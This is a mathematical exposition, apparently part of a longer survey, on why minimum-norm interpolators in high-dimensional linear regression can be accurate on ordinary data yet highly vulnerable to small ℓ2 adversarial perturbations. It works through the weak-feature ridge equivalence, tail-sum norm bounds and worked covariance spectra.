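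Ribeiro and Schön checked the ℓ2 predictions in simulations with ‖θ‖² = 2, σ² = 1 and n = 300, repeated ten times. They put the limits into the general lower and upper bounds rather than using the Gaussian formula, and the simulated risks followed these bounds closely. They measure error against the noisy response, so σ² is added to the standard risk. At δ = 2, their lower and upper bounds are 11 and 20.8 for γ = 2, and 4.2 and 8.0 for γ = 10.

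They observe that at δ = 2 the adversarial risk keeps falling after the standard risk has begun to rise, and that it can end up lower than it is with fewer features than observations. Comparison with the zero predictor explains this as well. For γ < 1, the squared length of the least-squares fit tends to ‖θ‖² + σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is never below ‖θ‖². An attack of radius 2 therefore adds at least 4‖θ‖² = 8 to the risk, and the noise in the response adds 1, for a total of at least 9. Predicting zero has a risk of only 3 under the same convention. Against such a strong attack, a model that has lost most of the signal has a lower adversarial risk than one that has learned it well.

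All of this concerns ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ1 norm of θ̂, which governs ℓ∞ attacks, does not shrink in the same way.

### Attacks in proportion to the inputs

The adversarial risk in the table also falls because the typical input length √p grows while δ stays fixed. With n = 300, an attack of radius 1 is 5.5% of the typical length at γ = 1.1 and 1.8% at γ = 10.

To remove this effect, Ribeiro and Schön divide every feature by √p, so that the inputs keep a length of about 1 however many features there are. This has the same effect as leaving the features alone and multiplying δ by √p. The fitted coefficients become √p times as large, so the squared length of the rescaled fit is about

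p(‖θ‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1)) = n(‖θ‖² + σ²γ/(γ − 1)),

where θ is still the true vector in the original units. As features are added, this no longer falls to zero. It levels off at (‖θ‖² + σ²)n, which grows with the sample. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that more training data makes the model more vulnerable.

In the running example, the squared length levels off at 3n. An attack whose length is 1% of the input's adds at least 0.0003n to the risk. This is 0.09 for 300 observations and 3 for 10,000 observations.

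Two thirds of the 3n comes from the signal, and the rest from noise. Rescaling also multiplies the true coefficients by √p, so their squared length becomes p‖θ‖². In this example, that exceeds the squared length of the fit whenever γ > 2. When perturbations are measured in proportion to the inputs, the true model is itself highly vulnerable if its signal is spread over very many weak coefficients, and a larger sample recovers more of those coefficients.

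The effect of noise stands out more clearly if the true vector has a fixed length c in the rescaled units. The squared length of the fit is then about

c²/γ + σ²nγ/(γ − 1).

The baseline δ²c² now stays constant while the noise term grows in proportion to n, as the lower bound for exact fits implies. The drawback of this convention is that the signal has variance c²/p, so with many features the responses are almost entirely noise.

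### The law of robustness

Growth of order √n in the length of the fit also agrees with the √(nd/P) law for general models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, state it as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a fitted function. This constant is the steepest slope of the function between any two inputs, and for a linear model it equals the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. The theorem makes assumptions about the responses, the inputs and the class of functions:

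- The observations are independent, the responses lie between −1 and 1, and they contain noise of average variance σ² > 0.
- The d-dimensional inputs satisfy isoperimetry. A function with Lipschitz constant L must then stay within about L/√d of its mean at most inputs, with larger deviations as rare as for a Gaussian. Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 qualify, as do uniform draws from the unit sphere.
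- The functions have P parameters of bounded size, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.

A function in the class fits part of the noise if its mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε. With high probability, every such function has a Lipschitz constant of at least order (ε/σ)√(nd/P), up to logarithmic factors. The full result also requires d to be sufficiently large.

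Bubeck and Sellke sketch the argument for responses that are random signs. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost constant at typical inputs, so it cannot be near +1 at many of them and near −1 at many others. The chance that one fixed function fits all n signs is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with P parameters contains about exp(P) appreciably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If nd/L² is much larger than P, almost certainly none of them fits all the signs. So L must be at least of order √(nd/P).

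Since P = d in a linear model and ε = σ² for an exact fit, the lower bound becomes σ√n, up to logarithmic factors. The floor for exact fits already gives the same order without a logarithmic factor, and it does not require bounded responses or isoperimetry.

The difference in constants is large too. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For a linear interpolator with 10,000 observations and inputs as concentrated as Gaussian ones, his lower bound on the length is at most about 0.1σ², whereas the floor is 100σ. The general law contributes a comparison with other models. A model needs about nd parameters to keep its slope bounded as n grows, and a linear model never has more than d.

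The law gives a necessary condition for smooth interpolation, so it does not guarantee that larger models will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can be enough. They place a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to the response there. The sum of the bumps fits the data exactly and has a bounded slope. But training a large model need not produce such a function. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* studies random-feature models, in which a fixed random layer transforms the inputs and training adjusts only the output weights. Peter reports that these models remain non-robust at every size, by the paper's measure of sensitivity. Certain linearised networks, by contrast, meet the law once they have about nd parameters.

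### How far one training set can stray from the limits

The limits of Hastie and colleagues describe typical training sets. Zhu and Lu ask how often a training set is much worse than typical. They set σ² = 1 and average over the noise and over a randomly drawn θ, so that the standard risk varies only with the training inputs. It then equals a constant plus the sum of the 1/Dᵢ². For fixed n and p, they prove that the probability of this sum exceeding a large number x is of order

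x^(−(p−n+1)/2).

This power law decays far more slowly than a Gaussian tail. The sum can exceed x only if at least one training input lies within a distance of order 1/√x of the span of the others. Its components in all p − n + 1 directions perpendicular to that span must then be that small, and each direction contributes a factor of order 1/√x to the probability, which gives the exponent. The proof requires features with a bounded density that is positive around zero, so it does not cover discrete features.

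When p = n + 1, the exponent is 1 and the expected standard risk is infinite. When p = n + 3, the expected risk is finite but its variance is infinite. Zhu and Lu simulated 200,000 Gaussian matrices for each of several shapes whose smaller dimension was 6. They estimated exponents of 0.495, 1.014, 2.105 and 3.290, where the theory predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. In the most extreme draws, a single tiny eigenvalue accounted for nearly the whole sum.

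When n and p grow together, such accidents become very rare. For γ > 1, the probability that the standard risk exceeds its limit by any fixed amount is

exp(−((γ − 1)/2 + o(1)) n log n),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the corresponding probability is at most exp(−cn²) for some constant c > 0, which is smaller still. Zhu and Lu call interpolation fragile on the strength of this gap, but the word needs some context. At γ = 2 and n = 300, the leading term alone is about e^(−856), far too small to matter in practice. The danger is real when p exceeds n by only a few features.

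An unlucky training set raises the adversarial risk more than the standard risk, because the same sum also enters the squared length of θ̂. Switching to a different interpolator does not help, because every interpolator's error includes the same noise term, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. With features of equal variance, every interpolator therefore has a standard risk of at least σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) on average over the noise. Zhu and Lu use this bound to show that the tail probabilities for any other interpolator decay no faster than the same power of x.

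## A few informative features among many weak ones

When every feature has variance 1, noise adds the same amount to the standard risk and to the squared length of θ̂. Features with very little variance break this link, because changing their coefficients hardly affects ordinary predictions. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, analyse a simple model of this kind. It has two groups of independent Gaussian features, all with mean zero:

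- d_S informative features of variance 1, which determine the response up to noise
- d_J weak features of variance λ/d_J each, whose true coefficients are zero.

Here λ without an index is the total variance of the weak features. Zhou and colleagues keep d_S fixed and let d_J go to infinity for each n, so the variance of each weak feature shrinks to zero while the total stays at λ. They point out that only this scaling keeps the length of the fit bounded and above zero. If the individual variances fell more slowly than 1/d_J, the fit would shift entirely onto the weak features and its length would go to zero. If they fell faster, its length would go to infinity.

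The running example has 10,000 observations, 5 informative features, λ = 100, σ = 1 and ‖θ‖ = 1. Calculations that need a finite d_J use ten million, which gives each weak feature a standard deviation of about 0.003.

### How weak features act as a ridge penalty

Let X_S and X_J hold the informative and weak columns of X. The entries of X_J X_Jᵀ are the inner products between the weak parts of the training inputs. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one weak part. It is a sum of d_J squares with mean λ/d_J, so it tends to λ by the law of large numbers. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d_J products with mean zero. Its standard deviation is λ/√d_J, which tends to zero. In the limit, therefore,

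X_J X_Jᵀ → λI.

The weak parts become perpendicular to one another, and each has length √λ. In the example, this length is about 10, so its square is about 100, while the inner product of two different weak parts is typically about 0.03.

This determines the cost of fitting whatever the informative features leave over. Suppose an exact fit has informative coefficients b_S. Its weak coefficients b_J must then satisfy X_J b_J = r, where r = y − X_S b_S is the vector of residuals. The shortest such b_J has squared length rᵀ(X_J X_Jᵀ)⁻¹r, which tends to ‖r‖²/λ. The whole coefficient vector then has squared length

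‖b_S‖² + ‖y − X_S b_S‖²/λ.

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises this sum. Multiplying it by λ gives ‖y − X_S b_S‖² + λ‖b_S‖², which is the objective of ridge regression on the informative features with penalty λ. Hence, in the limit,

θ̂_S = (X_SᵀX_S + λI)⁻¹X_Sᵀy  and  θ̂_J = X_Jᵀr/λ,

where r now stands for the residuals of that ridge regression. The interpolator as a whole reproduces every response, but its informative part is a regularised fit that does not. The weak coefficients store the difference, which is almost entirely noise when n is much larger than both d_S and λ.

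Zhou and colleagues derive the same limit directly from the closed form of θ̂. The equivalence also suggests regularising on purpose by adding features of pure noise to the data. *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020) proves that adding q such features, each with variance λ/q, makes the minimum-norm fit to the enlarged data behave like ridge regression on the original features as q grows. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) restates this theorem. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) shows that, with the right variance for the added features, the fit's performance approaches that of the best-tuned ridge regression.

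Muthukumar and colleagues describe the equivalence starting from ridge regression. Any ridge regression is a minimum-norm exact fit to data with one extra feature per observation, which is nonzero only for that observation. These extra features help fit the training data but don't affect predictions for new inputs. With very many weak features, the weak part of each training input plays almost the same role, because it points in a direction that no other training input shares.

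### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

For large n, X_SᵀX_S is close to nI. Ridge regression then multiplies each true informative coefficient by about n/(n + λ) and adds a random error of variance σ²n/(n + λ)². As d_J → ∞, the standard risk is therefore approximately

R ≈ (λ/(n + λ))²‖θ‖² + σ²d_S n/(n + λ)².

The second term is at most σ²d_S/n, so it vanishes as n grows for any λ. The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and it vanishes only if λ/n → 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that the standard risk tends to zero under this condition. They also note that the worst-case rate is best when λ grows in proportion to √n, which makes both terms of order 1/n. The running example uses λ = √n.

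With a finite number of weak features, the stored noise adds about σ²n/d_J to the standard risk. This agrees with the general formula of Bartlett and colleagues, because the critical index here is d_S and the effective rank of the tail is d_J. In the example, the shrinkage contributes 0.0001, the noise in the informative coefficients 0.0005 and the stored noise 0.001. The total is 0.0016, so the typical error in predicting the noiseless response is 0.04, even though the model exactly fits training responses whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

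*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) applies the same split, into an estimation error and a term for absorbing noise, to other norms.

### The length of the fit

The weak coefficients have squared length ‖r‖²/λ. When λ is much smaller than n, the ridge residuals have an expected squared length of about σ²(n − d_S), since estimating d_S coefficients removes d_S dimensions of noise. Adding the informative coefficients, whose squared length is close to ‖θ‖², gives the formula of Zhou and colleagues for λ that grows with n but more slowly:

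E‖θ̂‖₂² = σ²n/λ + O(1),

where O(1) is a term that stays bounded. The formula also holds for constant λ.

In the example, the noise contributes about 100 to the fitted vector's squared length and the signal about 1, so the fitted vector is about 10 times as long as θ. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, about 1% of the typical input length of √105, adds at least 0.1² × 101, or about 1, to the squared error. This increase is about equal to the noise variance and over 600 times the standard risk. Under the same attack, the true coefficients would have an adversarial risk of 0.01.

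The floor σ²n/m² from the earlier argument is about 95 here, so no exact fit to the noisy data could be much shorter than the minimum-norm interpolator. Zhou and colleagues also calculate the squared length of the ideal interpolator, the exact fit with the lowest standard risk. In the limit of many weak features, its average is ‖θ‖² + σ²n/λ, again about 101. The formulas so far are averages, but *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a matching upper bound that holds with high probability. Applied to this model, it limits the length to roughly ‖θ‖ + σ√(n/λ), or 11 in the example.

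A smaller λ/n reduces the loss of signal but lengthens the fit. The fit is accurate only if λ/n → 0, which removes the bias, but the noise part of its squared length is σ² divided by λ/n. If σ² stays fixed, the adversarial risk at any fixed radius therefore grows without bound as λ/n → 0. The table varies λ in the example, with d_J → ∞ and an attack radius of 0.1.

| λ | Standard risk | Squared length of θ̂ | Adversarial risk |
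|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 101 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 10.9 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

The adversarial risk is lowest, at about 0.15, when λ is somewhat below 2,000. This is still 15 times the risk of the true coefficients. A larger sample would barely lower that minimum, because for large n both the standard risk and the squared length depend on λ and n almost entirely through their ratio.

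If λ instead grows as √n, more data widens the gap between standard and adversarial risk. In the limit of many weak features, the standard risk with a million observations and λ = 1,000 is about a hundredth of its value at 10,000 observations. But the squared length is about 1,000, so the same attack adds about 10 to the squared error.

Part of the improvement down the table comes from holding the attack radius fixed while the inputs get longer, as with features of equal variance. If the radius instead scales with input length, the attack does about the same damage through the stored noise at every λ well above d_S.

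Zhou and colleagues also study exact fits that are slightly longer than the shortest one. As n grows, the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit tends to zero, but an exact fit 10% longer can have a standard risk of up to 0.21σ², because the weak coefficients can compensate for a wrong informative coefficient at every training input. Compensating for an error of 1 adds about n/λ to the squared length, or 100 in the example. A 10% increase in length is a 21% increase in squared length, which allows a squared error of about 0.21. The same extra length raises the damage from an attack by only about a fifth, so the choice among nearly shortest exact fits affects accuracy much more than robustness.

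### Why ordinary test data miss the weakness

A fresh input has a weak part about as long as those of the training inputs and nearly perpendicular to all of them. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) relates this geometry to the condition for benign overfitting. For two independent weak parts z and z′, the mean of (zᵀz′)² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of their covariance, and the mean squared length is the sum of the eigenvalues. The term n/R_{k*} in the benign overfitting formula is therefore n times the mean squared inner product, divided by the square of the mean squared length. This term is small when the overlaps between inputs are small even after being added up over the training set, and it is 0.001 in the example.

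The damage depends on how far an input extends along the stored vector θ̂_J. Fresh inputs have a standard deviation of √(λ/d_J), or about 0.003, in this direction. Because θ̂_J has length 10, this typically moves the prediction by only 0.03. The attack moves the input by 0.1, almost entirely along θ̂_J, which moves the prediction by about 1. The change to the input is only 1% of its length but more than 30 standard deviations in this direction. The probability that a fresh input extends that far by chance is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, so no feasible test set would contain one.

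Training inputs extend much further along the same direction than fresh inputs do. The inner product of each training input's weak part with θ̂_J must equal that input's residual, which is of size σ, so the input typically extends σ/‖θ̂_J‖, or about √(λ/n) = 0.1, along this direction. The variance along it in the training set is therefore about 0.01, a thousand times the true variance. The attack moves a fresh input about as far along this direction as a typical training input lies, which changes the prediction by about the size of the noise.

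The attack moves the input by only about 0.001 in the direction of the weak part of each of the 10,000 training inputs. An ordinary input extends about three times as far in each of these directions, but with random signs, so the contributions to the prediction mostly cancel. The adversary matches each sign to that of the stored noise term, so 10,000 contributions of about 0.0001 add up to 1. Hao and Zhang describe this as the attack undoing the near-perpendicularity that the low standard risk depends on.

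Deleting the weak coefficients after training shows how little test error has to do with the weakness. What remains is the ridge fit to the five informative features, which no longer interpolates. On ordinary inputs its predictions typically differ from those of the full model by 0.03. Measured against noisy responses, the two models have expected squared test errors of about 1.0006 and 1.0016. Under the attack of radius 0.1, their adversarial risks are about 0.014 and 1.1. The difference is easy to find without any attack by computing the norm of the coefficient vector. Looking at single coefficients would be less informative, because the weak ones are typically only about 0.003 in size. (There are ten million of them, which matters even more when an attack can change every feature.)

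The stored noise would raise the error on some ordinary test sets. If a test input repeats a training input, the interpolator returns the noisy response it fitted, and its squared error against the noiseless response is about σ². If 1% of test inputs were such repeats, the standard risk would be at least about 0.01, several times its value in the example. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) gives a similar intuition, that benign overfitting requires the test distribution to have vanishing overlap with the training data.

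Researchers studying accuracy had already hinted at the problem. Muthukumar and colleagues remark in a footnote that the worst case may be very different from the average case, and connect this to adversarial examples for neural networks. Zhou and colleagues warn that the sensitivity of interpolation methods may cause problems for robustness and privacy.

### Strong shrinkage, noiseless data and nonlinear responses

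If λ grows in proportion to n, say λ = cn, the length stays bounded but the model loses part of the signal. The informative coefficients shrink by a factor of 1 + c, and as n grows

R → (c/(1 + c))²‖θ‖²  and  E‖θ̂‖₂² → σ²/c + ‖θ‖²/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the model learns coefficients half as large as the true ones, and its standard risk is a quarter of the zero predictor's. If λ grows faster than n, the fit tends to the zero predictor.

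Without noise, the fit is again at most as long as θ, with squared length about ‖θ‖²n/(n + λ), so an accurate fit can also be robust. Noise is also harmless if σ² is well below ‖θ‖²λ/n, because the stored noise has squared length σ²n/λ, which is then small compared with ‖θ‖². In the example this threshold is 0.01, or a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

The noiseless result assumes that the response is a linear function of the features. Shamir drops this assumption and also lets the weak parts of different inputs have different lengths. Fitting a residual rᵢ then increases the interpolator's squared norm by rᵢ² divided by the squared length of that input's weak part, so the informative coefficients come from a weighted regression in which inputs with short weak parts count more. If the response is linear apart from noise, the weights do not matter in the limit. Otherwise, they can make the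 fit differ from the best linear predictor.

In one of Shamir's examples, the only informative feature x₁ is uniform on a symmetric interval, here [−1, 1]. The response is exactly exp(x₁), and the weak part of each input has squared length close to the response. The best linear predictor gives x₁ a coefficient of about 1.10, but the interpolator's coefficient tends to zero. The weak coefficients must then fit the entire response. Their squared length is about Σᵢ yᵢ²/yᵢ = Σᵢ yᵢ, or roughly 1.18n, so the fit becomes more vulnerable with every observation even though the data contain no noise.

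## General covariance spectra and the tail that absorbs the noise

In the model with weak features, the spectrum breaks clearly between a few directions of variance 1 and millions of directions with hardly any variance. In many other spectra, the variances shrink gradually from one principal direction to the next. The critical index k* still divides the directions into two groups, and the tail sum T = Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ replaces the total weak variance λ. Hao and Zhang prove that noise adds at least on the order of σ²n/T to the interpolator's squared length, compared with σ²n/λ in the model with weak features.

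### The theorem and its conditions

Hao and Zhang make the same assumptions about the features as Bartlett and colleagues, including independence after rotation to the principal directions. Overfitting counts as benign if, for some constant b in the definition of k*, four quantities tend to zero as n grows:

- Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ² → 0. The tail directions contribute almost nothing to the true response.
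- (T/n)² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ → 0. The shrinkage that the tail causes hardly distorts the high-variance coefficients.
- k*/n → 0. There are far fewer high-variance directions than observations.
- n/R_{k*} → 0. The effective number of tail directions is far larger than the number of observations.

These are all the terms in Tsigler and Bartlett's upper bound on the standard risk, so the standard risk also tends to zero. The theorem also requires the noise variance σ² to be much larger than T/n, in the sense that σ²n/T → ∞. The variance may shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than T/n.

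Under these conditions, Hao and Zhang's Theorem 1 states that for the minimum-norm interpolator and any ℓ2 attack radius δ > 0,

R(θ̂) → 0  and  R_adv(θ̂)/δ² → ∞,

both in probability over the training inputs. For the true coefficients, the second ratio is just ‖θ‖₂². If that stays bounded, the interpolator becomes as accurate as θ on ordinary inputs and infinitely worse under attack.

As with λ/n in the weak-feature model, T/n must be small for the fit to preserve the signal, but a small T/n gives the fit a large norm.

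### What the floor already gives

When σ² and λ₁ are fixed, the divergence follows from the lower bound for all interpolators. In this case, the noise condition implies T/n → 0. The k* directions outside the tail each have variance at most λ₁, so the total variance tr Σ is at most k*λ₁ + T. Since k*/n → 0 as well, tr Σ = o(n). The lower bound averages at least σ²n/tr Σ, which therefore grows without bound.

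The new bound divides by T instead of tr Σ, so it is larger by a factor of tr Σ/T. In the running example of the weak-feature model, with 10,000 observations, five informative features of variance 1 and a tail sum of 100, this factor is only 1.05. If each informative feature instead had variance 10,000, the floor σ²n/tr Σ would drop to about 0.2σ² because the inputs would be much longer, but σ²n/T would still be 100σ². Five directions cannot fit separate noise terms for 10,000 observations, however much the data vary along them, so the interpolator would still have to fit nearly all the noise with the tail.

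The difference also matters when the noise shrinks. If σ² lies well above T/n but below tr Σ/n, only the bound with T diverges.

### Adding up the noise direction by direction

The noise part of the expected squared length is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), so Hao and Zhang have to show that this trace is at least of order n/T. They adapt a method that Bartlett and colleagues developed for the standard risk.

Let zᵢ be the vector of the n training inputs' coordinates along the i-th principal direction, divided by √λᵢ so that each entry has variance 1. Then

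A = XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ  and  tr(A⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ.

The i-th term in the second sum, multiplied by σ², is the variance in the i-th fitted coefficient due to noise.

These terms are awkward to bound because zᵢ also appears inside A. The proof therefore isolates one direction at a time. Let A₋ᵢ = A − λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ be the sum without direction i, which is independent of zᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, leads to

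λᵢzᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ = λᵢzᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ / (1 + sᵢ)²,  where sᵢ = λᵢzᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the numerator is at least sᵢ²/(λᵢ‖zᵢ‖²), and ‖zᵢ‖² is close to n. The i-th term is therefore at least of order

(1/(nλᵢ)) · (sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ))².

It remains to show that sᵢ is not too small, which means that A₋ᵢ must not be too large. The tail part of the sum, A_{k*} = Σ_{i>k*} λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, has diagonal entries with mean T. Because r_{k*} ≥ bn, no single direction dominates the tail, and Bartlett and colleagues show that with high probability all n eigenvalues of A_{k*} lie within a constant factor of T. The high-variance directions add a matrix of rank at most k*, which can push at most k* eigenvalues of A₋ᵢ above this level. Since zᵢ is independent of A₋ᵢ and k* is much smaller than n, most of the squared length of zᵢ lies along the other eigenvectors. Therefore zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ is at least of order n/T,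 and sᵢ is at least of order nλᵢ/T.

The last step splits the sum at k*. For i ≤ k*, nλᵢ is at least of order T by the definition of the critical index, so the i-th term is at least of order 1/(nλᵢ). For i > k*, nλᵢ is smaller than T, so the i-th term is at least of order nλᵢ/T². The tail terms therefore sum to at least order nT/T² = n/T.

Because there may be infinitely many directions, the proof combines their bounds using a lemma of Bartlett and colleagues rather than adding up the probabilities that each bound fails. By this lemma, if each nonnegative term in a sum exceeds its own bound with probability at least 1 − η, then the sum exceeds half the sum of the bounds with probability at least 1 − 2η.

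The trace tr(A⁻¹) is also at most a constant times n/T, because all n eigenvalues of A are at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of A_{k*}, which is of order T. If σ²n/T and ‖θ‖₂ both stay bounded, so does the expected squared length of the fit, and the adversarial risk at a fixed radius cannot diverge. Hao and Zhang's condition on the noise is therefore necessary when ‖θ‖₂ is bounded.

Their constants are far from practical. For Gaussian features, the values listed in their appendix require b to exceed 10¹⁴, so the tail would need more than 10¹⁴ directions for every observation. A shorter argument for the interpolator avoids this. For any k < n, the first k directions add a matrix of rank at most k to the rest, A_k. The n − k smallest eigenvalues of A are then no larger, taken in order, than the n − k largest eigenvalues of A_k. Applying the inequality behind the floor to these eigenvalues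 and averaging over training sets gives

E tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) ≥ (n − k)² / (n Σ_{i>k} λᵢ).

Setting k = 0 gives the floor again. Setting k = k* gives (n/T)(1 − k*/n)², where the factor (1 − k*/n)² tends to 1 when overfitting is benign. This version doesn't require independent features. It also applies to every other interpolator, because the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest norm of any exact fit.

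### Why the tail is cheap in one trace and costly in the other

The noise contributes σ² times the following traces to the standard risk and to the squared length:

Standard risk: tr(XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²) = Σᵢ λᵢ²zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ

Squared length: tr(XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²) = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ

The first has an extra Σ in the middle, so it weights each direction by an additional factor of its variance. Up to constants and the common factor σ², the contributions are as follows.

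| | To standard risk | To squared length |
|---|---|---|
| One direction with i ≤ k* | 1/n | 1/(nλᵢ) |
| One direction with i > k* | nλᵢ²/T² | nλᵢ/T² |
| The whole tail | n/R_{k*} | n/T |

An ℓ2 attack of radius δ in effect replaces the weight λᵢ with δ², which is the same for every direction. In the running example, each tail direction has variance 0.00001, and an attack of radius 0.1 has δ² = 0.01. The noise stored in the tail therefore adds a thousand times as much to the risk under attack as on ordinary inputs, consistent with the earlier figures of 1 and 0.001.

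For a general spectrum, the tail's contribution to standard risk divided by its contribution to squared length is T/R_{k*} = Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ² / Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ. This is the average of the tail variances, weighted by the variances themselves. It is at most λ_{k*+1}, which is at most T/(bn). A spectrum whose tail absorbs the noise while adding little standard risk has a small average, so it also has the largest gap between standard and adversarial risk.

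Bartlett and colleagues study only the first trace and do not discuss adversarial examples. Their questions for further work concern nonlinear responses, dependent features, other loss functions and neural networks. Bartlett's (2022) lecture slides, *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, split a benign fit into a simple component that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" component that is useless for prediction but harmless. In linear regression the spiky component lies in the tail, and it is harmless only when harm is measured by the first trace. The abstract of Carmin.tv's *benign overfitting lecture 1* introduces benign overfitting and adversarial examples as two separate phenomena of deep networks.

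*How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) had already identified label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability in deep networks, with theoretical and experimental evidence. It also reports several wrong labels in the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR. Hao and Zhang add to this by showing how large the effect is in linear regression and how it depends on the covariance spectrum.

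### Two spectra worked out

Hao and Zhang illustrate their conditions with two spectra. The calculations below set b = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

The first example has infinitely many directions, with variances λᵢ = i^−(1+1/√n) and noise variance σ² = n^(−1/4). Approximating the sum by an integral gives a total variance of about √n · k^(−1/√n) beyond direction k, so r_k is about k√n and reaches n when k is about √n. For this k, k^(−1/√n) is close to 1 when n is large, so T is about √n and R_{k*} is about n^(3/2). Both k*/n and n/R_{k*} then fall as 1/√n, while σ²n/T grows as n^(1/4).

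| n | k* | R_{k*} | T | σ² | σ²n/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1,140 | 8.0 | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 95.5 | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 993 | 0.032 | 31.8 |
| 100,000,000 | 9,999 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 9,991 | 0.010 | 100 |

By the shorter argument, the last column times (1 − k*/n)² is a true lower bound on what the noise adds to the expected squared length. Hao and Zhang take θᵢ² = 1/(i log²(i + 1)), which makes the signal's squared length ‖θ‖₂² about 3.4. The lower bound is therefore about equal to the signal's squared length with 100 observations, and about 30 times the signal's squared length with 100 million.

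The second spectrum is λᵢ = 1/i, cut off at p = exp(n^(3/4)) features, with σ² = 1/log n. With 10,000 observations, p is about 10⁴³⁴, so the example is purely mathematical. The total variance beyond direction k is about n^(3/4) − log k, so k* is about n^(1/4), T is about n^(3/4) and R_{k*} is about n^(7/4).

| n | k* | R_{k*} | T | σ² | σ²n/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3,250 | 30.4 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
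| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 998 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 31,619 | 0.072 | 2.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 0.054 | 5.4 |

Here σ²n/T grows only as n^(1/4)/log n, so it takes about two billion observations to reach 10, compared with 10,000 if the noise variance were fixed at 1. The theorem is correct for this spectrum, but at any realistic sample size the noise would increase the interpolator's norm only modestly.

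Hao and Zhang give R_{k*} as n^(3/2) in this example instead of n^(7/4). The difference doesn't affect their conclusion, since n/R_{k*} tends to zero with either value.

In both examples, nearly all of the variance is in the tail when n is large, so T is close to tr Σ and either one gives almost the same floor. T has an advantage over tr Σ in other spectra.

### Which spectra are benign

Bartlett and colleagues determine which spectra in several families are benign under their own definition, which includes the condition r₀/n → 0. The table adds the approximate tail sum and the resulting σ²n/T.

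| Eigenvalues | Benign when | T | σ²n/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| i⁻¹ log^(−β)(i + 1), all i | β > 1 | log^(1−β)(n)/(β − 1) | (β − 1)σ²n log^(β−1)(n) |
| i^−(1+αₙ), all i | αₙ → 0 and nαₙ → ∞ | at most 1/αₙ | at least σ²nαₙ |
| i^(−α) for i ≤ p, with 0 < α < 1 | p/n → ∞ and p^(1−α)/n → 0 | p^(1−α)/(1 − α) | (1 − α)σ²n/p^(1−α) |
| about e^(−i/τ) + ε for i ≤ p | p/n → ∞, εp/n → 0 and log(n/(εp))/n → 0 | εp | σ²n/(εp) |

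The last column diverges in every row when σ² is fixed. In the lower three rows, this follows directly from one of the conditions for benign overfitting: nαₙ → ∞, p^(1−α)/n → 0 or εp/n → 0.

The first row covers a fixed spectrum in infinitely many dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that it must decay at almost exactly the rate 1/i. If the power of i is larger than 1, the tail decays too fast to absorb the noise, and if it is smaller, the total variance is infinite. Even at the right rate, accuracy improves slowly. With β = 2, k*/n falls only from about 14% at 10,000 observations to 9% at a million, while σ²n/T rises from about 72,000σ² to 11 million σ². The floor is about 25 times smaller than σ²n/T at 10,000 observations and 39 times smaller at a million. The gap widens because the total variance stays at 3.4 while T keeps shrinking.

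Hao and Zhang remark that their bound grows faster than linearly in nσ². This is true for a fixed spectrum, whose tail sum shrinks to zero as k* grows. In both of their examples, T increases with n, so the bound grows slower than linearly.

For the second row, Bartlett and colleagues give a standard risk of order 1/(nαₙ) + αₙ. This is smallest when αₙ = 1/√n, the value in Hao and Zhang's first example. A larger αₙ shrinks the tail sum, which preserves more of the signal but makes the fitted vector longer and increases the risk due to noise.

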